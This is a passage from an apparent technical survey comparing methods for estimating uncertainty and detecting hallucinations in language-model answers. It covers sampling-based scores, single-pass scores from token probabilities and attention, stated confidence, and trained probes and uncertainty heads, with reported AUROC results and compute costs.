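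If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, a beam search with M = 3 finds all three answers, and the uncertainty of "Paris" is exactly 0.1. Three random samples would miss "London" 73% of the time, and the estimated uncertainty would then be 0.

Real models spread some probability over answers that the beam search never finds, which biases the score. If the beam answers hold a share m of the total probability, the error can be at most 1 − m. Random sampling has no such bias, but its typical error can be as large as 1/(2√M). Beam search is therefore certain to be more accurate when

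m > 1 − 1/(2√M)

which is 0.842 for ten answers. Only 22.7% of the trivia questions met this condition. It describes the worst case, however, and beam search can be more accurate without meeting it, as long as the answers it misses resemble the ones it finds.

Fadeeva and colleagues scored the methods by the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 if rejecting the most uncertain answers works no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 if it always removes the worst answers first. With ten candidates, beam search raised the ratio for all six models they tested, by between 0.001 and 0.046, although some of these gains are within the margin of error for a single model. Beam search could also save compute. On trivia questions, it came close to its best with three to five candidates, while random sampling improved more slowly and stayed behind even with fifteen.

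Beam search loses its advantage over random sampling once answers reach about seven tokens, because random samples of that length seldom repeat each other. It also needs token probabilities, and ten beams take about as much decoding as ten samples. It is therefore a good method for short factual answers from a model the operator runs itself, but there is little reason to expect it to help with a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens.

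### Choosing the temperature

Temperature affects how informative each sample is, which matters when an operator has only a few. Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Temperature*, found no temperature that works best for every model and type of question. With Falcon-40B, semantic entropy from five samples worked best at 0.6 on trivia questions and at 0.3 on simple maths problems. With a smaller Falcon model, it worked best at 1.0 on the trivia questions. Finding the best temperature takes a labelled set of questions and many generations, and the search must be repeated for every new model or type of question.

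They suggest using a different temperature for each sample, and generated five answers at temperatures of 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0. Across four models and four sets of questions, the AUROC was on average 3.77% below that of the best single temperature. The shortfall was 5.34% for a fixed temperature that had worked well on other models and questions, and 5.85% for one picked at random. If the best temperature gave an AUROC of 0.80, the three approaches would give about 0.770, 0.757 and 0.753.

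Mixing temperatures takes no extra compute, but the gain is small. Tuning on other models was hardly better than guessing, which fits Farquhar and colleagues' impression that the method isn't very sensitive to such settings. The benchmark is also higher than an operator tuning on separate questions would usually reach, because the researchers picked the best temperature using the test questions themselves. But with mixed temperatures, the share of answers with a given meaning no longer estimates the model's probability at any one temperature, so an operator who calibrates the score has to use the same mixture from then on.

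### Combining agreement with confidence

The largest reductions in sampling come from combining agreement between answers with the confidence indicated by each answer. Every answer already provides some indication of confidence, either through its token probabilities or through a percentage that the model writes when asked. With both kinds of evidence, fewer answers may be enough.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply the two:

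U = u(y) · (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − s(y, yᵢ))

The first factor, u(y), is an uncertainty score computed from the token probabilities of the answer the user receives, such as its average negative log-probability. The second is the average difference in meaning between that answer and N samples. If the correct answer were distributed like the model's samples, the second factor would be the expected difference in meaning between the answer the user receives and the correct one.

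Suppose two delivered answers both have a u(y) of 0.5. If one differs from its samples by 0.1 on average and the other by 0.6, their scores are 0.05 and 0.30. An answer that means the same as all its samples scores near zero, even if it is oddly worded. So does a wrong answer that the model gives every time, whatever its token probabilities are.

An early version of the paper describes multiplying the factors as a heuristic, though it worked better in experiments than adding them. Vashurin and colleagues tested three base models on question answering, translation and summarisation. Multiplying the average log-probability score by the disagreement improved the prediction-rejection ratio in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. For Llama 3.1 8B on question answering, the ratio rose from 0.532 to 0.571, while semantic entropy reached only 0.397. A single answer therefore provided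 most of that performance, and the samples added a modest amount.

Using fewer samples matters most for reasoning models, because every sample is long. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) combined agreement between samples with the model's stated confidence, a method that needs no token probabilities. They tested three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. For each question they generated ten solutions, each with a confidence from 1 to 100. They then repeatedly drew K of the ten at random to see how well K samples would have worked.

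They scored the majority answer, breaking ties at random. Its stated confidence is the average confidence stated in the samples that gave that answer, divided by 100. The combined score is the plain average of this figure and the answer's self-consistency. The table shows AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is chance.

| Tasks | Stated confidence, K = 1 | Stated confidence, K = 8 | Self-consistency, K = 8 | Combined, K = 2 | Combined, K = 8 |
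|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.3 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| Science and engineering (STEM) | 73.8 | 78.3 | 75.5 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| Humanities | 68.5 | 72.6 | 71.3 | 74.9 | 77.0 |

In all three groups, two samples with the combined score beat eight samples with either score alone. Going from two samples to eight improved the combined score by another 4.2 points in mathematics and about 2 points elsewhere.

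Part of the explanation is that self-consistency with two samples can only be 1 or 0.5, which leaves many ties for stated confidence to break. Self-consistency alone had an AUROC of only 63 to 71 at K = 2. Two matching answers with an average confidence of 70% get a combined score of 0.85, while an answer with 95% confidence gets 0.725 if the other sample contradicts it. A disagreement lowers the combined score as much as a 50-point drop in stated confidence. If stated confidence is nearly always between 60% and 100%, the combined score ranks nearly every matching pair above every mismatched one and uses confidence to order the answers within each group. Moderate changes to the weights would hardly alter that order, and Del and colleagues found that almost any mixture of the two scores worked about equally well.

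The two scores also detect different errors. A model states its confidence after one line of reasoning, without information about where another attempt would have led. Agreement between samples provides that information, but it can't reveal low confidence in an answer the model reaches every time. Drawing six more samples makes either score less noisy but doesn't add the information it lacks. Del and colleagues found that the two scores ranked questions more similarly as K increased, which is why combining them helps most when K is small.

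Comparing K = 2 with K = 8 is complicated because the answer being scored changes with K, so the two AUROCs describe different sets of right and wrong answers. The majority of eight answers is usually right more often than a single answer, and the remaining errors are disproportionately ones the model makes repeatedly, which agreement detects badly. Sampling eight times may also give an operator better answers, but AUROC doesn't measure that improvement. The step from one sample to two is easier to interpret. When the two answers differ, the method picks one at random, so on average the chosen answer is exactly as accurate as a single sample. Adding the second sample raised the AUROC by 12.9 points in mathematics and 6.4 in each of the other groups.

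The mathematics average also depends heavily on 60 competition problems, which count for a third of it. On those problems, two samples with the combined score beat eight with stated confidence by 7.8 points, but the margins were only 0.6 and 0.2 on the other two maths tasks, which have over 1,300 questions each. The advantage is more consistent across all 17 tasks, with two samples using the combined score beating eight using either measure alone on 14 tasks and falling short by at most 1.4 points on the other three.

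Sampling fewer answers saves a lot of money with a reasoning model. K includes the delivered answer, so K = 2 means one extra sample. If the provider charges for the prompt only once, the earlier reasoning query with 5,000 output tokens costs $0.21 for one answer, $0.41 for two and $1.61 for eight at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices. Two answers therefore cost 2.0 times as much as one, compared with 7.7 times for eight.

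The combined score needs only text, so it would also work on closed commercial models that don't reveal token probabilities. Del and colleagues tested models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best current models. Stated confidence may be more or less informative in those stronger models. The tasks also had answers that software can compare directly. Free-form answers would need an entailment model to decide whether the two samples agree, which would add only two calls.

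## Scores read from a single answer

A model computes token probabilities, logits and attention weights as it writes an answer. A single-pass estimator turns these numbers into an uncertainty score without generating more answers, so the compute multiplier stays close to 1. Of the methods below, only stated confidence works from text alone, and the others need access to the model's internal numbers.

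### The probability of the whole answer

The simplest score is the negative log-probability of the greedy answer:

U = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ)

where p(yₜ) is the probability the model gave to the t-th token. Researchers had long used this as a baseline. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that it can stand in for sampling altogether.

One argument for measuring uncertainty from a single answer uses scoring rules, which are formulas for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of p gets a penalty of −ln p. The average penalty over a model's own answers is the entropy, which depends on the probability of every possible answer, so researchers have to estimate it by sampling. Under the zero-one rule, only the forecaster's top choice counts, and the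 average penalty is 1 − p(y*), where y* is the model's most likely answer. Calculating this requires the probability of only y*, and greedy decoding usually finds y* or an answer nearly as likely.

They also prove how many random samples are enough to estimate each quantity. Suppose half of the total probability lies on answers whose log-probability is within 0.5 nats of that of the most likely answer, y*. Six samples are then enough to estimate the log-probability of y* to within 0.5 nats with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing the same accuracy and confidence for the entropy takes 738 samples if the log-probabilities of all answers span 10 nats. Both figures are worst cases. The second applies to the entropy of exact wordings, not to semantic entropy, which is useful with ten samples or fewer. The proof shows that the probability of y* is easier to estimate than the entropy, but not that it is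 better at detecting errors.

Aichberger and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia, simple maths and questions typed into Google. The greedy answer's probability had an average AUROC of 0.721. The best of five sampling scores, discrete semantic entropy with ten samples, averaged 0.707. When another language model judged correctness, AUROC fell from about 0.72 on short phrases to 0.62 on full sentences for the greedy answer's probability, and from 0.71 to 0.61 for discrete semantic entropy.

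The greedy score works less well on full sentences because they can be worded in more ways, and the score counts the probability of only one wording. Adding up the probabilities of all wordings of the top answer would fix this, but estimating that total takes several samples, which is essentially self-consistency.

### The first token

Gabriel and Wang use even less of the answer. Their score, first-token confidence, comes from the first token of the greedy answer that carries content, after skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most likely candidates for that position, rescale their probabilities to sum to one, and compute

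φ = 1 − H / ln 100

where H is the entropy of those probabilities. The score is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely.

If the stronger of the two models asked for the capital of Australia gives a probability of 0.9 to the first token of "Canberra" and 0.1 to the first token of "Sydney", H is 0.33. Dividing H by ln 100 (4.61) gives 0.07, so φ is 0.93. If the weaker model splits its probability 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 among the first tokens of four cities, H is 1.28 and φ is 0.72. These entropies match those from the ten sampled answers earlier because each city begins with a different token. In such cases, a single step of the model gives the exact probabilities that sampling can only estimate.

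Ten equally likely candidates still give a score φ of 0.5, so φ should not be read as the probability that the answer is right. It is also misleading when different answers start the same way or the same answer can start in different ways. A model split between John Adams and John Quincy Adams when asked to name a president may put all its probability on "John" as the first word. A model that would always answer Canberra may split its probability evenly between starting with "Canberra" and starting with "The", which would lower φ to 0.85.

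Gabriel and Wang tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 short factual questions from each of two datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. For comparison, they drew ten samples at temperature 0.7 and measured the share that agreed with the greedy answer, either in meaning or word for word. The table shows average AUROC.

| Score | Answers generated | PopQA | TriviaQA | Mean |
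|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Word-for-word agreement | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence did slightly better than agreement in meaning among sampled answers and used about an eleventh of the compute for generation. The gain was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, and Gabriel and Wang describe the result as matching sampling rather than beating it. Combining the two scores raised the AUROC by another 0.021 on average, so the samples still contained some extra information.

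The comparison may also overstate the advantage of first-token confidence. Gabriel and Wang did not tune the sampling settings or test semantic entropy. The share of ten samples that agree can take only eleven values, so many questions get the same score, while first-token confidence can give almost any two questions different scores. Some of its lead could come from this finer scale.

*TRACE* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar score to Gabriel and Wang's, the probability of the first token, on a broader set of tasks and got less encouraging results. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.806 on TriviaQA, but 0.721 on arithmetic word problems, 0.590 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and 0.580 on multilingual questions about a passage. The first token is probably also uninformative for a reasoning model, which has usually produced its answer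 before it starts to write the final version.

### Attention to the previous token

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, add information from the model's attention weights. Each layer has several attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the computation for the current one. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, it wrongly answered a falcon. One head in the 29th layer put a high weight on the immediately preceding token throughout the answer except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply.

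Their method, RAUQ, finds such heads without labelled examples. In each layer, it picks the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token, then computes a confidence for every token in turn:

cᵢ = α pᵢ + (1 − α) aᵢ cᵢ₋₁

Here pᵢ is the token's probability, aᵢ is the chosen head's attention weight on the preceding token, and cᵢ₋₁ is the preceding token's confidence. The first token's confidence is its probability. α is 0.2 for base models. If the first two tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the second token's confidence is 0.61 when aᵢ is 0.6 and 0.25 when aᵢ is 0.1.

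With this formula, low confidence in one word also lowers the confidence scores of later words. After choosing a wrong name, a model may assign high probability to the words that follow from it, and a score based only on probabilities would count those words as signs of certainty. RAUQ averages −ln cᵢ over the answer for each layer in the middle third of the model and uses the highest average as the uncertainty score.

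RAUQ adds negligible computation. On an H100, Llama 3.1 8B took 1.16 seconds per query without RAUQ and 1.17 with it, compared with 6.40 for semantic entropy. An operator may still have to change its serving software, because commonly used fast attention routines don't store the attention weights that RAUQ needs.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested four base models with 7 to 10 billion parameters on twelve datasets. The AUROCs in the table are averages over the four models.

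| Score | Question answering | Summaries | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer log-probability | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Average log-probability per token | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| RAUQ | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Across all three tasks, RAUQ averaged 0.716 and semantic entropy 0.640. The average log-probability per token, which doesn't use attention weights, reached 0.710, so attention accounts for little of RAUQ's lead over sampling. Much of that lead comes from summaries, where semantic entropy is barely better than chance. Two summaries of the same article seldom imply each other, even if both are accurate, so the samples may fall into separate groups whether or not the model has made an error.

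For instruction-tuned models, Vazhentsev and colleagues raised α to 0.9, which leaves little weight on attention, and replaced the token's probability with a measure based on the entropy of all the candidate tokens. On two such models, RAUQ had a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.379, compared with 0.365 for average token entropy alone and 0.328 for semantic entropy.

The table also compares scores with and without a correction for length. On question answering, the whole-answer score did slightly better than the average per token, which agrees with Aichberger and colleagues' advice not to divide by length. Xu and colleagues found a larger difference in the same direction on four sets of questions, with AUROCs of 0.758 for the whole-answer score and 0.719 for the average. On summaries, the average did better, probably because a longer summary contains more arbitrary choices of wording. The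 whole-answer score is therefore the better choice for short factual answers, and the average for longer text.

Sampling sometimes does better than single-answer scores. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, maths and programming with five models. Two sampling scores, Deg and EigV, which measure how similar the sampled answers are to one another, did best overall. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' test, the same two averaged only 0.638 and 0.635. The summaries and translations in that test explain part of the gap, but even on question answering both scores reached only 0.69. Ou and colleagues also used other models, let some of them reason before answering, and graded calibration as well as ranking. They report that the best method depends on the task and on how the model generates its answer, so an operator can't safely choose one from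 a published average.

### Risky points within an answer

Average entropy can hide one very uncertain token. Suppose an answer has twenty tokens, nineteen with an entropy of 0.05 and one, the first digit of a date, with an entropy of 2. The average is about 0.15, the same as if every token had an entropy of 0.15. The average over a four-token stretch that includes the digit is about 0.54.

TRACE, the method Xu and colleagues propose, keeps track of such spikes. At every token, it records the entropy of the candidates and the surprisal, which is the negative log-probability of the token the model chose. It then combines three quantities:

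R = 0.4 D + 0.4 M + 0.2 L

D is an average entropy that gives more weight to early tokens, and M is the entropy of the most uncertain four-token stretch. L is the total surprisal divided by T^(1/4), where T is the number of tokens, so it adjusts for length less than an ordinary average does. For a sixteen-token answer, L is half the total surprisal, while the average is one sixteenth of it. The weights stay the same for every model and task.

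Xu and colleagues found that spikes predict errors. Among the third of answers with the lowest average risk, 22% of those with small spikes were wrong, compared with 55% of those with large spikes. The answers with large spikes also had a slightly higher average risk, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. Moving the risk values to different positions in the answer lowered TRACE's AUROC from 0.772 to 0.755, so where the uncertainty occurs also matters.

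The AUROC of 0.772 is an average over TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, the arithmetic problems and the multilingual questions. The best earlier single-answer score was the whole-answer log-probability, at 0.758. TRACE+, a version that fits a logistic regression to answers already marked right or wrong, reached 0.792. Without answer length as an input, its AUROC fell to 0.757, no better than the whole-answer log-probability. TRACE+ still ranked answers best when Xu and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, so it measures more than length. However, length patterns learned from one kind of question may not hold for another.

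TRACE modestly improves on other single-answer scores, but Xu and colleagues do not compare it with full sampling, so whether it does better or worse than sampling is unknown. The closest comparison is with scores that use several candidate answers from a beam search. On arithmetic problems, the best of these had an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.825 for TRACE, but TRACE did better on the other three datasets.

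### Stopping early

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a score needs the whole answer. Their score, Logit Magnitude, uses the logits before softmax turns them into probabilities. For each token, it takes the K highest logits, sets any negative ones to zero, and computes the length of the resulting vector:

uₜ = √(Σₖ max(ℓₖ, 0)²)

where ℓₖ is the k-th highest logit. This retains information that the probabilities lose. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, but the magnitudes are 2.2 and 19.1. A larger magnitude counts as more uncertain. Zhu and colleagues say little about why it should be, beyond the idea that tokens with strong logits have a large influence on the answer.

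The uncertainty score is the average of the M highest token scores. Generation stops when the answer ends, or earlier if the M highest scores have not changed over the last W tokens. With M = 5 and W = 10, which are close to the recommended defaults, generation must run for at least fifteen tokens before it can stop early.

Zhu and colleagues support the rule with a proof about the best possible estimate of correctness at each token. The expected squared error from stopping early equals the expected sum of the squared changes that the remaining tokens would have made to that estimate. Stopping early therefore loses little if those changes would be small. But the rule can only check whether the M highest scores have stopped changing, and the rest of the answer could still be informative, for example if the model makes its only mistake in the last sentence.

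The table compares Logit Magnitude with ten-sample methods on questions about news articles (NewsQA) and medical records (emrQA). The first three numeric columns are AUROCs.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Self-consistency | Logit Magnitude, stopped early | Tokens in full answer | Tokens before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, news | 0.761 | 0.766 | 0.750 | 15.7 | 11.7 |
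| Qwen3.5-4B, medical | 0.667 | 0.601 | 0.770 | 43.3 | 38.2 |
| Gemma4-4B, medical | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.740 | 21.5 | 17.8 |

One partial answer gave a much better uncertainty estimate than ten full answers on medical records, but a slightly worse one on news. Stopping early barely reduced reliability (the full answer's AUROC on the news questions was 0.751), but it saved only 12% to 25% of the tokens. The rule saves compute only when the system abandons the answer, because otherwise the model has to finish writing it for the user. It can also warn the user sooner. The savings could be larger for long answers, but Zhu and colleagues did not test any.

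Logit Magnitude may also not carry over between models. Adding the same number to every logit changes the score but leaves the token probabilities the same, so ordinary training on those probabilities doesn't determine the score's scale. Zhu and colleagues report that the method did poorly with Llama 3 on medical records, which they attribute to badly calibrated logits. Operators should test it on their own model before relying on it.

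### Scoring the prompt alone

MetaUE, also by Zhu and colleagues, produces a score before the model writes anything. A separate encoder with 2 billion parameters turns the prompt into a vector, and a small two-layer network predicts the Logit Magnitude score from that vector. Training changes only the small network. It needs no correctness labels because the target is the score from an earlier partial answer.

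On the news questions, MetaUE had an AUROC of 0.717 with Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 0.750 for the early-stopped score it approximates. Across all three question sets, its AUROC ranged from 0.717 to 0.733 with Qwen3.5-4B and from 0.617 to 0.719 with Gemma4-4B. A version trained on conversational questions did almost as well on news, at 0.715, but AUROC fell more when MetaUE was trained on general questions and tested on medical ones, or the reverse.

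MetaUE generates no tokens, but running its encoder takes compute. A 2-billion-parameter encoder does about half as much arithmetic per prompt token as a 4-billion-parameter model, which is a substantial addition when the prompt is a long document and the answer is twenty tokens. For a model with 100 billion parameters, it would add only about 2% to the compute needed to read the prompt. Logit Magnitude is more accurate and takes almost no extra compute once an answer exists, so MetaUE is mainly useful for decisions made before generation, such as sending a hard question straight to a stronger model. It also can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one to the same prompt.

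### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence is the easiest score to obtain. Gabriel and Wang asked for the likelihood that the answer was correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. In a related method, P(True), the model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true, and the score is the probability it assigns to the token "True". This method again requires token probabilities.

The extra compute depends on when the operator asks for the model's confidence. If the model writes the number at the end of its answer, five extra tokens add about 1% to the compute for the ordinary chat query. If the operator asks in a second request, the model has to read the prompt and the answer again. With a 50-token question about confidence and no caching, that adds 55%, which is still less than generating one extra answer from scratch.

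Without special training, a model's stated confidence gives mediocre results. In Gabriel and Wang's test, its AUROC ranged from 0.614 for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA to 0.782 for Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, stated confidence had the highest AUROC of any score, 0.774, so the choice of model matters more than the average of 0.700 suggests. Xu and colleagues got a similar average of 0.697 for stated confidence and 0.715 for P(True).

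Models tend to state their confidence as one of a few round numbers near the top of the scale, such as 90 or 95. This makes them overconfident and weakens the ranking, because many answers tie. Suppose a model states 95% for nine in ten of its correct answers and seven in ten of its wrong ones, and 80% for the rest. If we pair each correct answer with each wrong one, the wrong answer has the lower confidence in 27% of pairs and ties in 66%, so the AUROC is only 0.60. Fitting a calibration curve could turn the 95% into a realistic figure but couldn't separate the tied answers.

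When stating its confidence as a number, a reasoning model has more evidence to use than a model that answers immediately. It may have tried another method, found a contradiction or failed to recall a fact, and all of that is in its context. This should help it separate well-supported answers from guesses, but it isn't clear how much it helps in practice. The reasoning models that Del and colleagues tested had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.74 from a single solution, but on different and mostly multiple-choice questions, so the figures can't be compared directly with the 0.70 above. Reasoning can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer if every step builds on the same early mistake.

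### Long answers, several claims and confident errors

Single-answer scores work best when the answer is a name, a number or a short phrase, and correctness depends on a few tokens. In a long answer, most of the uncertainty is about wording. If a reasoning model writes 5,000 tokens and gives each a probability of 0.98, the log-probability of the whole text is −101. Another 500 such tokens would lower it by 10, while an even choice between two answers would lower it by only 0.69. Averaging per token removes most of the effect of length, but a single doubtful token among thousands then barely changes the score.

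A single score is also less useful when an answer makes several claims. If a biography contains ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, there is a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. A score for the whole biography doesn't identify which claim to check, and the first token is relevant to at most one of them. Scoring each claim from its own tokens would be more useful, but the software would first have to find where each claim begins and ends. Even locating uncertain tokens may not be enough, since TRACE+ had an AUROC of 0.927 for errors in numbers and arithmetic, 0.836 for wrong names or phrases, and only 0.607 for unsupported factual claims.

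Neither scores of this kind nor sampling can reliably detect an error that the model makes with confidence. Vazhentsev and colleagues examined wrong answers that RAUQ had scored as safe and found that most were common misconceptions. To catch these errors, an operator needs evidence from outside the model, such as a document search or a human reviewer.

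## Probes and heads trained on correctness labels

Most scores computed from a single answer use fixed formulas that researchers expected to track errors. The alternative is to label a set of answers right or wrong and train a small module to find the signals that separate them. The language model's weights stay frozen, so its answers don't change.

Researchers collect a few thousand answers from the model and label each one, either by comparing it with a reference answer or by having a stronger model check it. They also store signals the model computed while writing each answer, such as hidden states or attention weights, and train the probe or head to predict the label from them. The trained probe or head then uses the same signals while the model writes a new answer, and outputs a probability that the answer is wrong.

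Because the labels come from outside the model, a trained module might detect errors that the model repeats every time, which sampling can't do. This works only if the model's internal states differ between those errors and correct answers. If the model learned a falsehood the same way it learned facts, the states may not differ.

### Linear probes

The simplest module is a linear probe, which computes

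p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state of one token at one layer, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If w · h + b is 2, the estimated probability of an error is 0.88, and if it is −2, the probability is 0.12. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so the probe has 4,097 parameters. Running it takes less than a millionth of the arithmetic the model needs for one token.

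Phillips and colleagues list a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues among the early work on predicting correctness from a model's activations. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) describes two papers that followed in 2023. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on hidden states to recognise false statements, and Slobodkin and colleagues trained a linear model to recognise questions that have no answer. Both papers relied partly on text that the model had not written, and both scored whole passages. Later researchers mostly labelled the model's own answers, and some began to score individual phrases.

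Anyone who trains a probe has to choose a layer. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probe accuracy levelled off in the second half of the network, and a probe near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.914 on TruthfulQA. Phillips and colleagues instead tune the layer for each model.

The token a probe reads determines what its score describes. A probe on the last token of the prompt scores only the prompt, as MetaUE does. A probe on the answer's tokens can distinguish a good answer from a bad one, although most of the evidence may be in a few tokens. If a model writes "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the final digits are wrong.

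Phillips and colleagues compared semantic entropy from 32 samples with a correctness probe that scores the prompt and needs no extra answers. They trained the probe on 4,000 questions, tested on 1,000, and averaged the results over several models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy did better on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.804 against the probe's 0.771. The probe did better on MMLU, a set of exam questions that need more reasoning, with 0.679 against 0.663. Neither difference is larger than the variation between models.

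### An uncertainty head for individual claims

A linear probe uses one hidden state at a time. Shelmanov and colleagues designed a larger uncertainty head that scores each claim separately by combining signals from the whole answer.

For each token, the head takes the attention weights on the few tokens immediately before it, from every attention head in every layer. Mistral 7B, one of the models tested, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so looking back two tokens gives 2,048 weights. The head also takes the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates for each token. A first network compresses these inputs into a shorter vector and adds a marker to the tokens that belong to the claim being scored. A small transformer then combines information across tokens. The head averages the results over the claim's tokens and turns the average into a probability that the claim is false.

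RAUQ, the untrained attention method described earlier, picks one attention head per layer by a fixed rule, whereas the uncertainty head learns from labels how much weight to give each of the 1,024 attention heads.

The head has about 10 million parameters and uses 40 MB of memory. It added 4.9% to the time needed to generate and score 800 texts. That figure excludes splitting answers into claims, which GPT-4o did in the experiments. Shelmanov and colleagues expect that a small specialised model could do this with negligible overhead. They also released heads that score single tokens and don't need claims.

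They trained the head on biographies and tested it on biographies and seven other subjects. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the method flags. The area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and random scoring gives an area equal to the share of claims that are false. The best untrained method in most of the tests combines token probabilities with an entailment model. The table also includes a head with a similar transformer but different inputs, mainly hidden states.

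| Subject | Random score | Best untrained method | Head on hidden states | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
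| Historical events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The drop from 0.66 on biographies to between 0.34 and 0.56 on other subjects overstates the decline in performance, because those subjects had fewer false claims to find. The lead over the best untrained method was 0.16 on biographies and 0.10 to 0.23 on the rest, so it did not consistently shrink on new subjects. A head trained on English biographies with another model, Gemma 2 9B, also beat the untrained methods in Russian, Chinese and German. But all of these prompts ask for an encyclopedia-style account of something famous, so they are a weak test of performance on unfamiliar material.

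None of the baselines samples whole answers repeatedly. The experiment therefore shows that the head beats other scores read from one answer, but it does not compare the head with full sampling.

The uncertainty head led the hidden-state version by 0.05 on biographies and by an average of 0.08 on the other subjects. Shelmanov and colleagues attribute the hidden-state version's weaker results to overfitting, in which a module learns patterns in its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. Hidden states contain a lot of information about the topic, so a module trained on 3,300 biographies could learn that claims about minor politicians are often false, which would not help it judge claims about films. Attention to the last two tokens contains much less information about the topic. Modules that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, whereas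 those that used attention sometimes had not begun to overfit after ten.

### Catching invented details as the model writes

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) compared trained probes with semantic entropy in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Their probes detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. An entity has a clear beginning and end, so software can highlight it while the model is still writing the rest, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence.

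The linear probe reads a layer 95% of the way through the model and scores every token. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Training first treats every token of an invented entity as wrong, then gradually shifts to requiring a high score on only one of them, since most tokens in a phrase like "born in 2002" may be correct.

They also tested a version with low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's layers. The adapters improve detection but change what the model writes. Without a constraint, they cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU from 70.9% to 63.4%. Penalising changes to the model's output probabilities brought accuracy back to 71.2% and lowered AUROC by less than 0.01.

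Semantic entropy had to be adapted to long text. For each entity, the adapted method cuts the answer off just before the entity, samples ten short continuations and groups them by meaning. An answer with 40 entities therefore needs 400 continuations. If each entity is five tokens long and each continuation can be up to twice that length, the continuations take at most about 4,000 extra tokens. The table gives AUROCs for two Llama models.

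| Test | Semantic entropy, 8B | Linear probe, 8B | Probe with adapters, 8B | Semantic entropy, 70B | Linear probe, 70B | Probe with adapters, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Trivia | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Maths problems | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

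The probes' lead over sampling is widest on long text, where semantic entropy counts variety among correct continuations as uncertainty. For example, a model that has just written "she also won" could name any of several real awards.

The labels probably favour the probes as well. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the entities using web searches, both for training and for the long-text tests. It agreed with a human checker on 84% of 50 entities, and in a controlled test it wrongly flagged 15.8% of correct entities. Obeso and colleagues also counted an entity as invented if Claude could not verify it. A probe can learn which details this labelling process tends to reject, whereas semantic entropy does not use that information.

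The maths results avoid this problem, because their labels depend on whether the final answer is right, and the probes had no maths in their training data. The linear probe scored 0.007 below semantic entropy with the smaller model and 0.071 above it with the larger one. Semantic entropy samples ten full solutions here, which takes far more compute than running the probe, so even a tie is a good result for the probe.

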